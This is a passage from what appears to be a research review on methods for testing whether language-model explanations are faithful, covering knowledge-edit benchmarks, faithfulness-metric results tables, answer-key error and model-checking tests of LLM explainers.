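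Grammar can provide known reasons without any retraining. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a model that chooses "are" over "is" for the right reason must have used "keys". Test sentences differ in whether they resemble the model's training text and in whether the evidence is grammatical or depends on meaning. Serrano points out that researchers easily overlook this choice, and treats it as something to study. A model can also get one sentence right because of how often "cabinet are" and "cabinet is" occur, so the grammatical rule is better evidence of a model's true reason when the model follows the rule reliably.

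To test a written explanation, researchers can plant a hint in the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the model mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out the hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, because a short text cannot report the whole computation. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that failed because they left out the hint passed other faithfulness tests. This is a good reason to be cautious about the hint test, but those other tests need checking too. Leaving out the decisive hint is also a serious omission for anyone who wants to know why the answer changed.

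### Editing what a model knows

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes the false explanation much harder to spot by creating two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version receives the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first version but not to the second, even though it is as fluent as the "lawyer" explanation and supports the same answer.

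They built four tasks this way:

- **Fact-checking** uses yes/no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". One version learns that Lyon is the capital of France, so it can reach "France" only because Paris is a French city, and an explanation about capitals is unfaithful.
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of an apple, a dog and a grape are fruit. One version has the usual facts and the other has the apple as an animal and the dog as a fruit, so the answer is two in both.
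- **Multi-hop reasoning** combines several facts. Someone with either three or four children has fewer than someone with seven.

In the main experiment, the "edit" is a sentence in the prompt that states the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava supplied the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the fact that differed. They compared six tests, two of which were simulatability, with a smaller language model as the observer, and Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP. The other four alter the explanation and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Early answering keeps only the first third of the text, filler tokens replaces every character with three dots, and adding mistakes swaps a word for its opposite. In these three, a larger fall counts as more faithful. The fourth, paraphrasing, rewords the explanation, and a smaller fall counts as more faithful.

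The insertion test and CCT were not eligible because they require the model to write a new explanation after each change, which would break the link between the prepared explanations and the edits.

Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Gemma 2 9B and then Qwen 2.5 7B, with half credit for ties:

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
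| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |
| Early answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
| Filler tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
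| CC-SHAP, reasoning before answer | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |

Filler tokens did best overall and was the only test significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. The two tests for explanations written after the answer did poorly. Simulatability scored almost exactly at chance, and CC-SHAP's only high figure came from the analogy task, which turned out to be unreliable.

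### Probabilities against yes/no answers

The four tests that alter the explanation originally recorded only whether the answer changed. On Qwen, measuring the fall in probability instead gave a higher diagnosticity in 12 of 16 comparisons. On fact-checking, diagnosticity rose from 0.500 to 0.828 for the filler-token test and from 0.496 to 0.756 for the early-answering test. Three of the four exceptions involved the paraphrasing test, which scored poorly in both versions.

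The yes/no version fails mainly because of ties, in which the model's answer stays the same whichever explanation the dots replace. The first version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper, from February 2025, gave ties no credit, and the yes/no form of filler tokens scored only 0.008 on fact-checking. That score and the later figure of 0.500 together imply that about 98% of the pairs were ties and that the rest split evenly.

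Siegel and colleagues found that recording only whether the answer changed worked nearly as well as using probabilities. But their scores summarized thousands of insertions, while each comparison here involves only two explanations of one answer.

Even when a test uses probabilities, other choices in its design can reverse the conclusion. The February version also took the absolute change in probability, so an alteration that made the model more confident counted in the explanation's favor. After Zaman and Srivastava switched to the signed change and gave ties half credit, the filler-token test's score rose from 0.280 to 0.893 for Gemma on fact-checking. The February version concluded that all the tests often failed to beat chance and that paraphrasing was the most reliable, whereas the published version recommends filler tokens.

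### What the winning test measures

The dots themselves may matter very little. Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the whole explanation with a single set of three dots, and diagnosticity rose for both models on all four tasks, to between 0.661 and 0.962. This replacement turns both explanations in a pair into the same text. If the model's answer is also the same, its probability after the replacement is identical for both and cancels out of the comparison. The test then compares only how probable the answer is given each original explanation. This would explain why using stars, dashes or dollar signs instead of dots left Qwen's result on fact-checking at exactly 0.948.

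That comparison is easy when the prompt states the edited fact, because an explanation that repeats the prompt will support the answer better than one that contradicts it. Outside this setup, a persuasive argument could also make an answer more probable even if it played no part in producing it.

Two further experiments with Qwen suggest that the easy setup affected the scores. In one, Zaman and Srivastava changed the model's weights with an editing method called MEMIT, so the new fact no longer appeared in the prompt. The filler-tokens test fell to 0.498 on fact-checking and 0.496 on counting, but reached 0.768 on analogy. The fact-checking result is hard to interpret because many of those edits failed. On counting, MEMIT's edits were more reliable than the edits in the prompt, but the test still scored at chance. In the other experiment, the fact stayed in the prompt but the model wrote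 the explanations, and the filler-tokens test scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks. Some of those explanations never mentioned the edit, so there may have been little difference for any test to find.

The results also vary between similar models. On fact-checking, the filler-token test scored 0.828 with the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.578 with the version trained to follow instructions. On counting, with the 32-billion-parameter model, the filler-token test scored 0.942 while the paraphrasing test scored 0.117, far below chance. Rewording may have damaged the explanations in much the same way as the filler tokens did. The two tests would then give opposite results, because the filler-token test gives higher scores for a large fall and the paraphrasing test for a small one.

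### When the answer key is wrong

An edit may not install the intended reason. A model told that Lyon is the capital of France may go on relying on what it learned about Paris in training, and the explanation labeled unfaithful would then be the true one. Suppose the labels are right for a share e of the pairs, and a test picks the truly faithful explanation with probability a in every pair. Its measured diagnosticity is

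D = e · a + (1 − e)(1 − a)

A test with a = 0.9 would score 0.74 if 80% of the labels were right and 0.42 if 40% were. If half were right, every test would score 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava check their edits by comparing the probabilities that the edited model assigns to the text of the two explanations. The explanation meant to be faithful was nearly always the more probable one on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogy. They therefore call the analogy results from prompt edits unreliable, so CC-SHAP's 0.939 for Gemma supports no conclusion. The check is sensible, but it uses the model's own probabilities, so the faithfulness labels are not entirely independent of the kind of evidence being examined. A model could also assign a sentence high probability because the prompt contains it, without using that sentence to answer.

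Sun argues more broadly that faithfulness labels from such frameworks hold only relative to a particular task and intervention. Negative results are still useful, because a test that cannot detect a reason researchers have successfully installed is unlikely to be trustworthy when the reason is unknown. Positive results are harder to generalize from, especially to explanations of ordinary judgments with several overlapping reasons.

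### Model checking

Researchers can calculate some of the facts that explanations rely on exactly. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses such facts to test language models as explainers of other systems. These systems are agents that choose a series of actions, such as a robot crossing a slippery grid where a move to the right succeeds only 80% of the time. A model checker, a program that analyzes every state such a system can reach, calculates the best possible chance of reaching the goal from each position and after each available move. If a language model picks a move as the best one when another move has a higher chance, its answer is provably wrong.

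Gross and Spieker asked three language models about seven small environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a stock-trading task and a dam. The questions covered the best and worst actions, which of two states was safer, and whether every route to the goal passed through a given state. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.70, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B averaged 0.43, below the 0.51 from random answers. The questions were deliberately hard; on randomly chosen ones, Gemma 3 1B scored 0.55, about the same as guessing.

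Performance in one environment did not reliably predict performance in another. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing but only 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. Some of the category scores in these averages are noisy, since several jump from 0 to 1 with different test cases.

The exact answers concern the environment and optimal behavior in it. Gross and Spieker argue that a language model needs this knowledge to explain any agent faithfully, but this seems too strong. Suppose an agent moves left because it has wrongly learned that left is safe. An explainer could report that mistake accurately without knowing the best move. Another explainer might know the environment perfectly and still invent a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the agent's choice. The same software can also analyze one agent's fixed strategy, but it would then calculate the consequences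 of the agent's choices, which may differ from the reasons for them.

The study provides even less evidence about a language model's explanations of itself. Gross and Spieker acknowledge that correct answers don't show that a model's wording is faithful to its own computation. They also don't evaluate any test based on the output distribution. They calculate the probabilities of events in the environment, and they grade the language models only on their answers.

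Model checking could still refute a factual claim in a self-explanation. If a language model chose to move right and its explanation was that right was the safest option, the calculation could prove that another move was safer. But the choice might have depended on that false belief, in which case the explanation would be faithful even though the decision was bad. To find out, researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about how safe each move is and measure whether the probability of moving right changes.
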